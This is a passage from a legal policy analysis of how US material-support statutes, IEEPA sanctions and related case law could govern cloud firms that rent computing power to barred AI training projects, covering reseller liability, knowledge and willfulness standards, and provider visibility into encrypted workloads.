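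Breyer thought this far too speculative. He wrote that the "relief" the plaintiffs had in mind was recognition under the Geneva Conventions. He argued that the legitimacy argument had no natural limit, because independent praise, which the statute permits, probably does more for a group's reputation than coordinated teaching. He added that the Court had protected Communist Party members who did not share the party's unlawful aims, regardless of any legitimacy their membership gave the party. The majority answered that Congress had drawn a workable line at coordination, and that help with a group's lawful activities makes it easier for the group to attract money and goods.

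Other critics focused on the work the ruling would stop. The ACLU (2010), which had filed a brief for the Carter Center and other peace organizations, said on the day of the decision that the law thwarts efforts to persuade groups to give up violence and puts disaster relief at risk. David Cole of Georgetown's law school, who argued the plaintiffs' case, contended that Congress had no evidence for applying the ban to speech like theirs. The Department of Justice replied that the plaintiffs' motives were irrelevant given Congress's findings. It added that because they had conceded in the lower courts that the government could forbid all support for al Qaeda, their real quarrel was over which groups to include. The concession weakened their constitutional argument but did not show what effect teaching the PKK international law would have.

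A compute law could raise the same problem for safety researchers. Suppose a researcher offers to teach a listed foreign project how to secure its model against theft or shut it down. Under the majority's reasoning, Congress could probably forbid this, because the project might use the time and credibility it gained to continue training. A law limited to machines and access to them would not cover such advice, and would avoid most of the dispute that divided the Court.

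### How far chips free other resources

The claim that aid frees resources is stronger for chips than for lessons in international law. The PKK probably wouldn't have paid for Fertig's lessons, so getting them from him probably wouldn't have saved it money. A rented chip, as in the earlier chatbot example, can free one the project already owns. Even Breyer, who dissented, listed computer training with money and food as support that is fungible, meaning it can replace other resources. He also mentioned computer programming as a service that a group could divert or that could free funds for terrorism. He didn't discuss renting out machines, but his examples suggest that the dissenters would have had little difficulty with a ban on it.

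There is a complication, though. Congress was thinking mainly of contributions, and a cloud firm sells its service. A group that receives a free $8.64 million of computing time can spend the same sum on something else. A project that pays $8.64 million for the time has nothing left over. What it gains is access to something that the law was meant to make hard to get. Suppose that its only alternative is a smuggler's cluster at $5 per chip-hour, a figure assumed for illustration. The rental at $2 then saves it:

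4,320,000 chip-hours × $3 = $12,960,000

If the project could rent equivalent chips for $2 from many other firms, the saving would be close to zero. The argument therefore depends on how scarce the ban makes compute, which depends on how many other suppliers obey it.

The majority's other reasons apply to computing power with varying force. A confidential rental through a reseller gives a project almost no legitimacy, because nobody hears of it. Harm to relations with allies could be a strong reason if the ban came from an international agreement, since other members would resent an American firm supplying a project they had all agreed to stop. The Court also gave weight to both groups' long record of killings. Congress would have a weaker record to cite against a laboratory that had only trained a model without a license, so a compute statute should contain its own findings on how such projects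 obtain and shift computing work.

### Whether renting out machines is speech

Under the test in *Humanitarian Law Project*, the First Amendment probably doesn't much restrict a ban on renting computing power to a barred project, so those findings would matter less. The Court applied the stricter standard because the plaintiffs' crime would have consisted of communicating a message. A cloud firm would commit its crime by giving the project access to machines, regardless of what the firm said or the machines computed. The plaintiffs conceded that Congress could ban "financial aid and non-speech support".

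The developer has a better First Amendment argument than the cloud firm, because it may use the chips to make a model whose text it wants to publish. The Supreme Court considered a somewhat similar claim in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), where the video app, its Chinese owner and people who post on it challenged a law banning the app unless it was separated from Chinese control. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but found the law content-neutral, because it was aimed at a foreign adversary's control, and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. By analogy, a compute ban based on the size of a training run or the lack of a license should face no more than intermediate scrutiny. A ban on supplying projects whose models criticize the government would restrict content and would probably be struck down.

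Advice from engineers, which cloud contracts for large clusters may include, is different because a ban on "technical assistance" would apply to some of their conversations based on what they say. *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder for a government to defend such a ban by calling the conversations conduct. Colorado had forbidden licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. According to Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*, lower courts had treated this as regulation of professional conduct, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that, as applied to a counselor who only talked with her clients, the law restricted speech by viewpoint and needed more rigorous scrutiny. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report Volume 33 Issue 10* notes that the Court relied partly on *Humanitarian Law Project*.

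*Chiles* also bears on an argument that the 2010 decision left open. The government had suggested that speech coordinated with terrorists might be unprotected, like the words that form a criminal conspiracy, but Roberts declined to consider the point because the government had not developed it. The law professors Bambauer and Volokh point out that the Court in *Chiles* rejected Colorado's related claim that the counseling was speech integral to unlawful conduct. The vote was 8 to 1, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). The majority included Justice Elena Kagan, who as Solicitor General had signed the government's brief in *Humanitarian Law Project*.

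Courts could still uphold a ban on technical help for listed foreign projects. The ban would apply based on the subject of the advice rather than the engineer's opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld a ban of that kind in 2010. The government would need evidence that the help advances forbidden training. That evidence should be easier to find against an engineer who repairs a failing training run than against a lecturer on the Geneva Conventions.

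### When the barred project is American

Roberts wrote that the Court did "not suggest" that Congress could extend the same ban to support for domestic organizations, which left the question undecided. He was discussing speech, so the remark casts little doubt on a law against renting machines to a US laboratory. But several of the majority's reasons would be weaker for such a law. The government had stressed that section 2339B restricts Americans' dealings with foreign entities, and the Court deferred to Congress and the executive partly because the case involved foreign affairs.

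A Ninth Circuit case about an Oregon charity gives some idea of what changes. OFAC had designated the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation's Oregon branch and frozen its assets. The Multicultural Association of Southern Oregon wanted to hold press conferences, issue press releases and run public education seminars jointly with the charity. In 2011 the court held that the association had a First Amendment right to do so, according to Georgetown Law's summary, *al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep't of Treasury* (2011). The court issued an amended opinion the next year, *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012).

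According to the Charity & Security Network, the court distinguished *Humanitarian Law Project* largely because the charity was domestic and its funds were already frozen. If a charity can't spend its money, helping it with a press conference frees no money for terrorism. Similarly, if a court had already taken control of a US laboratory's chips, helping the laboratory with publicity would free no computing power for training. But renting new chips to the laboratory would still let it resume training.

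In a letter to the Speaker of the House, the Solicitor General contrasted the association's specific plans with the vague ones in *Humanitarian Law Project* and quoted the Ninth Circuit's view that the Supreme Court's reasons "apply much more weakly" to a domestic branch. The government decided in June 2012 not to seek Supreme Court review, according to the Charity & Security Network. The ruling therefore binds federal courts in the western states, where many US AI companies are based, but not those elsewhere.

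Its other holdings may be a bigger obstacle to a compute law than its holding on speech. The court held that OFAC violated due process by failing to give the charity notice of the charges, and by using classified evidence without providing a summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it. It also held that freezing the charity's assets without a warrant was an unreasonable seizure under the Fourth Amendment. A law requiring a cloud firm to withhold a US laboratory's code and partly trained model could face the same objection, because the firm would be acting on the government's orders. Congress could address this by letting the firm suspend access immediately and requiring the government to get a warrant promptly if it wants to keep the files from their owner.

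## When an ordinary commercial service counts as support

Unlike the plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project*, who had chosen the groups they wanted to help, a cloud firm usually accepts almost anyone who can pay. It publishes its prices and gives a barred project the same service as a bank or a university. American courts have often been lenient with such suppliers, but mostly in cases about helping someone else commit a wrong. The firm would have a much weaker defense if the law banned the supply itself.

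### What "providing" covers

The U.S. Code gives examples of "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", including financial services and lodging. Doyle lists others, such as communications equipment, facilities and transportation. Businesses sell most of these to the public every day. Lodging is the closest to a cloud rental, because a cloud firm rents out its chips by the hour much as a hotel rents out rooms by the night. The comparison is an inference from the wording, not a court's ruling, but it is hard to see how a court could count a rented room as support and exclude a rented cluster.

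Neither section 2339A nor section 2339B defines "provides". According to Doyle, at least two lower federal courts have suggested giving the word its ordinary dictionary meaning in section 2339A, roughly to supply something for support. Under section 2339C, on terrorist financing, the term includes "giving, donating, and transmitting". Neither definition requires a gift or special terms, so a cloud firm could not defend itself by showing that it charged the listed price.

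Because the definition is so broad, the knowledge requirement is the main protection for ordinary merchants. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), which Doyle quotes, the Supreme Court said that courts should normally presume a knowledge requirement if a law would otherwise punish traditionally lawful conduct, especially if the penalty is severe. Renting out computers is traditionally lawful, so if Congress created a 15-year felony of supplying a barred project without mentioning knowledge, courts would probably still require it. A legislature that wanted strict liability would have to say so clearly, and courts would be more likely to uphold it if the penalty were a fine rather than prison.

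### A satellite channel, two webmasters and a computer company

The closest case to a prosecution for selling cloud computing is that of Javed Iqbal, whose Brooklyn company, HDTV Ltd., sold satellite television service. The Treasury put sanctions on Hezbollah's television station, Al-Manar, in March 2006, and federal agents arrested Iqbal that August. Prosecutors first charged him under IEEPA and later under section 2339B, alleging that the station had paid HDTV thousands of dollars to carry its broadcasts. Hezbollah had been on the State Department's list since 1997 and was well known to own the station, so Iqbal would have struggled to claim ignorance. He pleaded guilty in December 2008 to providing material support to Hezbollah and was sentenced to 69 months in prison. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether an ordinary contract to carry broadcasts counted as material support.

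Sami al-Hussayen, a Saudi computer science student at the University of Idaho, went to trial. He had volunteered as webmaster for an Islamic organization whose sites carried, among much else, clerics' statements endorsing suicide attacks. Prosecutors charged him mainly under section 2339A, arguing that he ran the sites to recruit and raise money for violence in places such as Chechnya and Israel. They relied on the sites' contents and many intercepted emails and calls. His lawyers replied that he had done technical maintenance on sites that published other people's speech. In June 2004 the jury acquitted him of every terrorism charge but deadlocked on several visa and false-statement charges, and he agreed to deportation.

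Babar Ahmad, a Londoner, helped run websites that sought money, recruits and equipment for fighters in Chechnya and for the Taliban in Afghanistan. A Connecticut company hosted one of the sites, which gave prosecutors there a connection to the case. They charged Ahmad but not the company. Ahmad fought extradition for eight years, pleaded guilty to material-support charges in December 2013 and was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison.

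InfoCom, a firm in Richardson, Texas, sold computers and hosted websites, including the site of the Holy Land Foundation, a charity that the government later shut down for funding Hamas. In 2004, a jury convicted five brothers who worked at InfoCom, the Elashis, of offenses connected with unlicensed computer shipments to Libya and Syria. In 2005, a second jury convicted three of the brothers and the company of dealing in the property of Mousa Abu Marzook, a Hamas leader under US sanctions who had an investment in the firm. The web hosting was part of the background to these cases, but neither jury convicted anyone for it.

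No company in these cases was convicted simply for hosting a customer's website. Prosecutors did best when the defendant knowingly dealt with a listed party (Iqbal and the Elashis) or admitted organizing the support (Ahmad), and worst when they had to show a jury what a technician intended (al-Hussayen). This pattern is some evidence for basing a compute offense on the customer's identity, but four cases are too few to prove much, and al-Hussayen's jury also had to consider free speech.

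### Sugar, morphine and the seller's stake

Older cases about dual-use goods show when courts treat a seller as a partner in the buyer's crime. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the federal appeals court in New York threw out the conspiracy convictions of suppliers who had sold sugar, yeast and cans to people running illegal stills. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a seller does not join a crime merely by continuing a normally lawful business, but must promote the venture and "make it his own". The Supreme Court affirmed the result later that year on the narrower ground that the evidence did not show the suppliers knew of the distillers' conspiracy.

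*Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943) came out the other way. A mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo sold morphine to a small-town doctor in South Carolina who was passing it on illegally. By late 1939 it was sending him at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month. A Bureau of Narcotics agent had told the company in 1936 that convicted physicians were using it as a source, and that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. On that measure:

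5,000 half-grain tablets × 2 × 12 months = 120,000 quarter-grain tablets a year

120,000 ÷ 400 = 300 times an average doctor's needs

Casemine's commentary on a later gun case describes *Direct Sales* as the Supreme Court's standard example of culpable help, and also mentions the company's discounts and high-pressure selling.

The Court also relied on what the company was selling. Anyone could buy sugar, but morphine was a restricted drug with few lawful buyers, so a huge order was itself a sign of illegal use. Advanced chips fall in between. US law restricts their export, but a company in Ohio can rent a thousand of them for many lawful purposes. If Congress required a license for large rentals, the analogy with morphine would be much stronger, because an unlicensed bulk customer would look suspicious from the start.

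### Social media, guns and internet access

Three recent decisions have made it harder to hold a general supplier responsible for what customers do. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs argued that social media companies were responsible for an ISIS attack because they had known the group used their platforms, had recommended its posts through their algorithms and had done too little to remove it. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrong, and that ISIS had received no special treatment. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court's concern that "ordinary merchants" might otherwise be held liable for any misuse of their goods.

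Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers concerned sales through intermediaries. Federal law shields gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, but the Congressional Research Service explains that a lower court let Mexico proceed under an exception, on the theory that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales. The Supreme Court reversed 9–0 on June 5, 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*). The justices had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold through independent distributors, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. A cloud firm that knows only that some of its resellers probably serve barred projects would be in much the same position.

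The third decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), is closest to cloud computing because it concerned a continuing service. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a contractor for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox claimed that its system of warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying. A jury awarded Sony and the other music companies $1 billion.

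On March 25, 2026, the Court ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a supplier is liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if it induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. A service counts as tailored only if it has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the rule far too generous to providers. Under it, Sotomayor wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who says another company cut him off for piracy. She would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability available and let courts infer intent from near-certain knowledge. Cox still won under her test because a notice identified a connection, not the person using it. Some of Cox's customers were regional internet providers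 with thousands of users of their own. Sotomayor compared them to the gun distributors, and the comparison would fit a compute reseller equally well.

### Why a direct ban changes the result

All of these rulings, from *Falcone* to *Cox*, concern responsibility for someone else's wrongdoing. The families in *Taamneh* sued under section 2333 of title 18, which lets victims of international terrorism claim triple damages and, since 2016, covers those who aid and abet an attack. They had to connect the companies to the attack. A prosecutor under section 2339B doesn't have to prove an attack or a shared purpose, because the crime is complete once the defendant knowingly supplies a listed group.

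If prosecutors charge aiding and abetting instead, they face a test roughly similar to the civil one, according to a passage of *Taamneh* that the law firm Rieders Travis quotes. Doyle writes that a helper is guilty only if somebody else commits the crime.

A compute law could therefore make a firm guilty of a crime without making it liable for later damage. Suppose the cloud firm knowingly rents to a listed project, believing that the project will only run a chatbot, and the project trains a model that somebody uses to attack a hospital network. Under a ban modeled on section 2339B, the rental is a crime. If the hospital sued the firm for aiding and abetting the attack, the hospital would probably lose under *Taamneh*, because the firm's only connection to the attack was its usual service.

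*Cox* gives drafters another reason to outlaw the supply as well as the training run. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that when Congress makes helpers liable, it ordinarily does so expressly, and the justices declined to extend the copyright rules beyond the Court's own precedents.

A direct ban still raises the concern about ordinary merchants, but in a different form. ISIS is a listed organization, and the plaintiffs in *Taamneh* said that the companies knew it was using their platforms. Read literally, section 2339B might treat hosting an account that a company knows belongs to ISIS as providing a service. Companies have so far depended largely on prosecutors' restraint. Congress could give compute suppliers firmer protection, for example by shielding firms that promptly suspend a customer after receiving a specific notice. Copyright law similarly protects internet providers that cut off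 repeat infringers, but Sotomayor argued that *Cox* had made this protection obsolete because providers no longer face the liability it covers. On her reasoning, protection for compute suppliers would influence their conduct only if the underlying ban exposed them to a real risk of liability.

### Three ways of selling the same chips

Courts have looked at whether a service was tailored to the wrongdoing, whether the volume was unusual and whether the supplier continued after a warning. The table applies material-support and sanctions law to three compute sales. Its conclusions are inferences from the cases and assume that the project is on a published list.

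| Sale | Aiding and abetting a forbidden training run | Direct ban on knowingly supplying the project |
|---|---|---|
| A self-service account, opened online under a false name | Not liable | Not guilty |
| A dedicated cluster of 1,000 chips, rented through a reseller | Probably not liable, unless staff worked to make the run succeed | Guilty if staff learned who the user was |
| The same cluster, renewed after a government letter names the project as its user | Uncertain | Guilty, unless the firm honestly believed the letter was wrong |

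The self-service account is an easy case because the sale was automated and nobody at the firm knew the customer. It also matters less because a large project would need many accounts. Suppose each account can hold eight chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a full account would cost $11,520 for 30 days, and a project would need 125 of them to match the cluster in the running example. Chips spread across separate accounts would be little use for large-scale training, though the project could still run finished models on them or test small ones.

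A dedicated cluster generates much more evidence. Before a firm sets aside 1,000 chips for six months, its staff will usually discuss network layout, storage, start dates and credit with somebody. The resulting service is not tailored in the sense used in *Cox*, since the same machines could design drugs or forecast weather, though lawyers might still call it tailored. The customization helps a prosecutor because it puts engineers in contact with the user. An engineer who spends a week on calls with the barred project's technical team will find it difficult to claim that she knew only of the reseller.

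The size of an order means little unless it is compared with what the customer could lawfully use. The doctor in *Direct Sales* had no honest need for 300 times the normal supply. A reseller with forty established clients may well need 1,000 chips, but a three-month-old company with two employees and no clients probably doesn't. A strange order alone proves only that the supplier should have asked questions, which doesn't establish knowledge unless the supplier deliberately avoided the answer.

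The two kinds of law differ most when a firm renews a customer's service after a warning. Cox won despite receiving more than 160,000 notices, so continuing to serve a customer after notice is weak evidence of a shared purpose, at least in copyright cases. Under a direct ban on knowing supply, the same notice can establish the required knowledge, depending on its contents. A letter naming the reseller, the cluster and the barred project gives the firm almost all the information it needs, but a bulletin advising cloud firms to be careful with resellers in Southeast Asia contains nothing about this customer. Sotomayor's approach would also give weight to the specific letter, because a firm that renews after reading it is almost certain whom it is helping.

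The government's letter could also be mistaken. If a firm suspends a cluster because of it, an innocent reseller may sue for breach of contract, but if the firm ignores it, the firm risks prosecution. An agency that sends such letters should therefore disclose as much of its evidence as it can and give the reseller a quick way to respond.

### What a provider can see of an encrypted workload

Cloud firms have deliberately limited what they can see. According to Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption of stored data, and Amazon and Microsoft let customers hold their own keys. All three also sell "confidential computing", which processes data inside a protected part of the hardware so that even the cloud firm cannot read it. Amazon staff who maintain these systems can use only a restricted set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.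 Lu found no public indication that the three firms examine the content of models that customers train.

The firm still has its billing and usage records, which in the running example would show 1,000 chips in use almost constantly for 180 days. But if the customer used confidential computing, the firm could not find out what the model was for or whether the project had promised a regulator not to train it.

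Encryption therefore makes a ban on supplying computing for a forbidden purpose much harder to enforce, because the supplier can honestly say that it could not see the purpose. It has little effect on a ban on supplying a listed project, because the supplier can identify the project from contracts, payments, support calls and login records. The effect on a ban on unlicensed runs above a certain size falls between these two, because the supplier can still measure how much computing it sells, but a project can split its run to stay under the limit.

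Lu argues that Congress would create constitutional problems if it required cloud firms to inspect their customers' data. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches and generally does not restrict private ones, but a private firm that searches mainly to help the government can become its agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court decided that Google had not become a government agent by scanning files for child sexual abuse material. The law required Google to report such material when it found it, but did not require it to search. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud firms avoided the problem because it required firms to report certain foreign training runs they knew about, but not to scan for them. Searches under a new duty to inspect customers' training data would be harder to defend as the firms' own choice.

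If a cloud firm's software flags a workload as suspicious and no employee checks it, investigators who open the files without a warrant may learn more than the firm did. The federal appeals courts Lu surveys disagree about whether investigators may do this with flagged images. Flags on training runs would probably be less reliable than flags on images that match known files, so the government would have a weaker argument for skipping the warrant.

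Lu also contends that forcing a firm to write decryption tools would be compelled speech under the First Amendment. That claim is bolder, because it depends on treating the code as expression. She thinks it is much easier to defend requiring reports of objective figures, such as the processing power used and the length of a run. A compute law could require firms to keep and report those figures, and let investigators obtain the contents of a run with a warrant. For confidential workloads, though, a warrant served on the cloud firm may produce only encrypted files, and investigators would need to get the keys from the customer.

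## IEEPA's civil fines without fault and prison terms for willful violations

The terrorism offenses all require proof that the supplier knew something about its customer or the customer's plans. Under IEEPA sanctions, the government can fine even a supplier that did not know whom it was serving, but it can send someone to prison only for a willful violation.

### What section 1705 punishes

Section 1705 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets both punishments. It forbids anyone to break a rule, order or license made under IEEPA, to attempt or conspire to break one, or to cause a violation. The president must first issue an order forbidding particular dealings, and OFAC usually fills in the details by regulation. Congress added conspiring and causing in 2007. The ban on causing a violation could matter for resellers, because a reseller that lies about its customer may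 cause a cloud firm to break an order that the firm is trying to obey.

The maximum civil penalty is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The statute sets the fixed sum at $250,000, but agencies normally raise such figures for inflation every January. OFAC (2025) raised it from $368,136 to $377,700, where it remains in 2026. The 2026 adjustment depended on consumer price data for October 2025, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce because of a government shutdown. The White House budget office therefore told agencies to keep their 2025 figures, in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026). The freeze also covers export-control penalties, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026).

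Before 2007 the maximum civil penalty was $50,000, however large the deal. On the $8.64 million rental in the running example, that would have been about 0.6 percent of the price, which a firm could have treated as a cost of doing business.

A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Under OFAC's penalty rule, *Penalties* (2022) in the Code of Federal Regulations, these criminal penalties are also subject to the general federal statute on fines, which can raise the maximum fine to twice the gain or loss from the offense.

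The government has ten years from the latest date of the violation to bring a civil or criminal case. Congress added this limit in April 2024. A long period suits a compute ban because investigators may not learn of a hidden rental until, say, a former employee of the reseller tells them.

### Why a fine needs no fault

Section 1705 imposes criminal penalties on a person who "willfully" commits an unlawful act, but its civil clause covers "any person who commits" one and mentions no mental state. Courts usually treat such a difference between neighboring clauses as deliberate. Under *Staples*, courts presume that the government must prove knowledge to convict someone of a crime, but that presumption doesn't help a company facing only a civil fine. OFAC has to show that the transaction took place and that an order or regulation forbade it. A company that made careful checks is still liable,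 although OFAC's guidelines reduce its penalty.

An order's wording can still make liability depend on fault. The Iran regulations forbid supplying someone in a third country only if the supplier has "knowledge or reason to know" that the goods or services are intended specifically for Iran. Orders that block a named person's property are often stricter. The 2014 order on Russia and Ukraine forbade providing services to a blocked person or for that person's benefit, with no knowledge requirement. A cloud firm that believed its reseller's convincing lie would not violate a compute order that used the Iran wording, but it could owe millions of dollars under one that used the Russia wording.

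Blocking rules also extend to companies that appear on no list. The Russia regulations also blocked any company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by a blocked person. A similar rule for compute would cover a shell company from the day the barred project formed it, which would solve much of the problem of new and renamed projects under section 1189. But it would be harder for cloud firms to follow than a list, which they can search in seconds. Tracing the owners of a new company in Southeast Asia may take weeks and still fail, and without a fault requirement, the firm could be fined for serving a blocked company it had tried and failed to identify.

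### Exxon and the need for fair notice

Even when the government can fine someone without proving fault, constitutional due process requires it to give fair notice of what it forbids. Exxon successfully challenged an OFAC fine on this ground.

In April 2014 the Treasury sanctioned Igor Sechin, the president of the Russian oil company Rosneft, but not Rosneft itself. The next month Exxon made eight contracts with Rosneft, which Sechin signed for Rosneft. OFAC decided that by signing them Sechin had provided Exxon with a prohibited service, and it fined Exxon $2 million, or $250,000 per contract, the fixed sum in the statute.

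Judge Jane Boyle, a federal judge in Texas, threw out the fine in *Exxon Mobil Corporation et al v. Mnuchin et al* (Boyle, 2019). The test was whether a company acting in good faith could have identified OFAC's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and other public statements. Boyle accepted that signing a contract could be a service, but the regulations did not explain when somebody "receives" a service, and it was unclear whether an incidental benefit was enough. Some White House and Treasury statements described sanctions on Sechin's personal assets, while others described a ban on doing business with him.

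OFAC had warned companies in 2013 not to enter into contracts signed by a sanctioned minister, but that guidance concerned Burma. OFAC had also cautioned in its own regulations that it might interpret similar wording differently in different sanctions programs, so Boyle would not let the agency rely on the Burma guidance. In August 2014, almost three months after Sechin signed, OFAC published guidance that clearly covered Exxon's situation.

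Exxon had never asked OFAC whether the contracts were allowed. Boyle counted this against the company and called its decision "risky—and perhaps imprudent", but she held that OFAC was still responsible for making its rule clear. She ignored internal OFAC emails that showed confusion, because companies cannot see them. She also ignored newspaper reports, because companies should not rely on them for compliance.

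The Exxon decision came from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it. It also concerns uncertainty about the rule rather than about the facts. A cloud firm deceived by its reseller could not use Exxon's argument, because it knows what the order forbids. A firm might use it if it rented chips to an unlisted university and the researcher who signed the contract was personally on the list. An agency that issued a compute ban in a hurry would be especially open to such claims. OFAC first published its Russia regulations in abbreviated form and promised fuller ones later. A new compute agency would do better to publish answers to the obvious questions before it fined anyone.

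### What "willfully" requires

For a criminal conviction, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Defendants have often argued that prosecutors must prove more, drawing on *Ratzlaf v. United States* (Ginsburg, 1994), which concerned a law against splitting up cash transactions to keep a bank from reporting them. The Supreme Court held that the defendant had to know that splitting the transactions was illegal, and that knowing about the bank's duty to report was not enough.

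*Bryan v. United States* (Stevens, 1998) limited defendants' use of ignorance of the law as a defense. Sillasse Bryan had other people buy pistols for him in Ohio, promised to file off the serial numbers and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners. Prosecutors had no evidence that he knew federal law required a dealer's license. The Court upheld his conviction 6–3 because he knew his conduct was unlawful, even if he didn't know which law he was breaking.

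Appeals courts have since applied *Bryan* to IEEPA. In *United States of America v. Homa International Trading Corp* (2004), Mazyar Gavidel, a Manhattan businessman who had moved $277,045 to Iran through Dubai, argued that transferring money wasn't a "service" under the embargo. The Second Circuit disagreed, defining a service as the performance of something useful for a fee. Renting out a cluster of chips easily meets that definition, even if the chips never leave the building. A sanctions order on services should therefore avoid the doubt about "export" that affects S. 321.

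The evidence of willfulness against Gavidel was strong. His bank had twice refused suspicious transfers, and each time OFAC had written to him about the embargo. He also used code words, describing transfers as sales of newspapers or tea. His 70-month prison sentence also covered money laundering and other offenses.

In *United States v. Mousavi* (Ikuta, 2010), Seyed Mousavi, a California businessman, had agreed for $50,000 to help a Kuwaiti company bid for a mobile-phone license and set up a bank and a leasing company in Iran. He argued that he had promised only future services, and to a company outside Iran. The Ninth Circuit held that the regulations covered indirect services and that the agreement itself was a prohibited transaction. On that reasoning, a cloud firm could violate a similar order on computing power by signing the rental contract, before it supplied any computing power.

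Mousavi also argued that IEEPA rules are so technical that prosecutors had to prove he knew about OFAC's licensing system. Ikuta replied that even *Ratzlaf* had not required knowledge of a particular provision. Prosecutors had to prove Mousavi knew that doing business with Iran was illegal, but not that he knew he could have applied for a license. The jury could infer that he knew it was illegal from the income he hid on his tax return and from his experience arranging trips to Iran. Because of US restrictions, he had to obtain visas through Pakistan's embassy and route travelers through third countries. According to Sanction Law's *Seventh Circuit Makes Quick Work of Defendant’s “Willfulness” Jury Instruction*, another appeals court used the same test for services to people on OFAC's list.

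The Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Jalal Hajavi* (2025) has the facts closest to a sale through a reseller. Hajavi's Florida company exported construction equipment to trading companies in the United Arab Emirates, and some of it went on to a buyer in Iran. He argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew it was illegal to ship goods to the Emirates for re-export to Iran, as well as to ship them to Iran directly. The trial judge told the jury that Hajavi had to know about the bans on both export and re-export, though not their text or numbers. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to 24 months in prison. The appeals court affirmed in an unpublished opinion, which carries less weight as precedent.

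The evidence against Hajavi included a 2009 subpoena with an explanation of the Iran rules and a 45-minute visit in 2014 from a BIS agent, who told him that re-export to Iran was illegal and that he "can't self-blind". He also lied to her about where he shipped and later helped create false invoices for a drill. The Eleventh Circuit said prosecutors must prove the defendant knew that the conduct was illegal and knew the facts that made it illegal. They can prove both with circumstantial evidence, including official warnings.

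These cases suggest an inexpensive way to enforce a new compute ban. An agency could hold meetings at the large cloud firms to explain that the ban covers rentals and resales, and record who attended. A sales director who attended would have trouble claiming later that she thought the ban covered only chip sales.

### Suspecting the truth and avoiding it

The BIS agent's warning not to "self-blind" resembles a doctrine that the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A person is willfully blind if she:

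- believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists; and
- takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

*Global-Tech* was a civil case about a company that had copied a patented deep fryer, but the Court took its test for willful blindness from criminal law. The Court distinguished willful blindness from negligence and from recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk.

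A sales director meets both parts of the test if she thinks a reseller is very probably a front and tells her staff not to ask about it. Having doubts and forgetting to follow them up would not satisfy either part. Prosecutors would ordinarily also have to prove that she knew it was illegal to supply the project. Export-control law defines knowledge more broadly and does not require the government to show deliberate avoidance.

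### The maximum penalties for the running example

Suppose that the barred project is foreign, that the president has blocked its property under IEEPA, and that the order forbids providing services for its benefit, directly or indirectly. The maximum civil penalty for the whole rental is:

$8,640,000 × 2 = $17,280,000

If OFAC listed the project only on day 60, the illegal part of the rental would be worth $5,760,000 and the maximum civil fine would fall to $11,520,000. In either case, the maximum doesn't depend on what the cloud firm knew, but the firm's knowledge determines whether it also committed a crime. The table compares IEEPA's willfulness standard with a compute version of section 2339B, which would require the firm to know who the customer is but not to know the law.

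| What the cloud firm knew | Crime under IEEPA | Crime under a version of section 2339B |
|---|---|---|
| It checked the reseller carefully and believed its lies | No | No |
| The order file contained the project's email domain, but nobody noticed | No | No |
| Its sales director strongly suspected the truth, stopped staff from finding out and knew that supplying the project was illegal | Probably | Probably |
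| It knew that the user was the listed project, but believed the ban covered selling chips and not renting them | No | Yes |
| It knew who the user was and renewed the rental after its lawyers called it illegal | Yes | Yes |

In the last case, the executives responsible could each face up to 20 years in prison. The company's maximum fine would ordinarily be $1 million per offense, far below the civil maximum for an honest mistake. Prosecutors could seek up to $17.28 million under the general statute on fines if a court treated all the revenue as gain. For a company, a criminal case therefore adds mainly a conviction and its consequences, since only the people who work there can be imprisoned.

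### Whether a compute law should copy this structure

Fines without fault would deter willful ignorance better than any rule that requires knowledge, because a firm would gain nothing by keeping its staff uninformed. The maximum fine also grows with the size of the deal. OFAC can impose a fine without a jury, although the company can sue afterwards, as Exxon did.

Fines without fault are a useful deterrent only if firms can uncover the truth by checking. If a reseller's forged documents would deceive any reasonable investigator, the fine punishes a firm for bad luck and gives firms a reason to drop honest resellers too.

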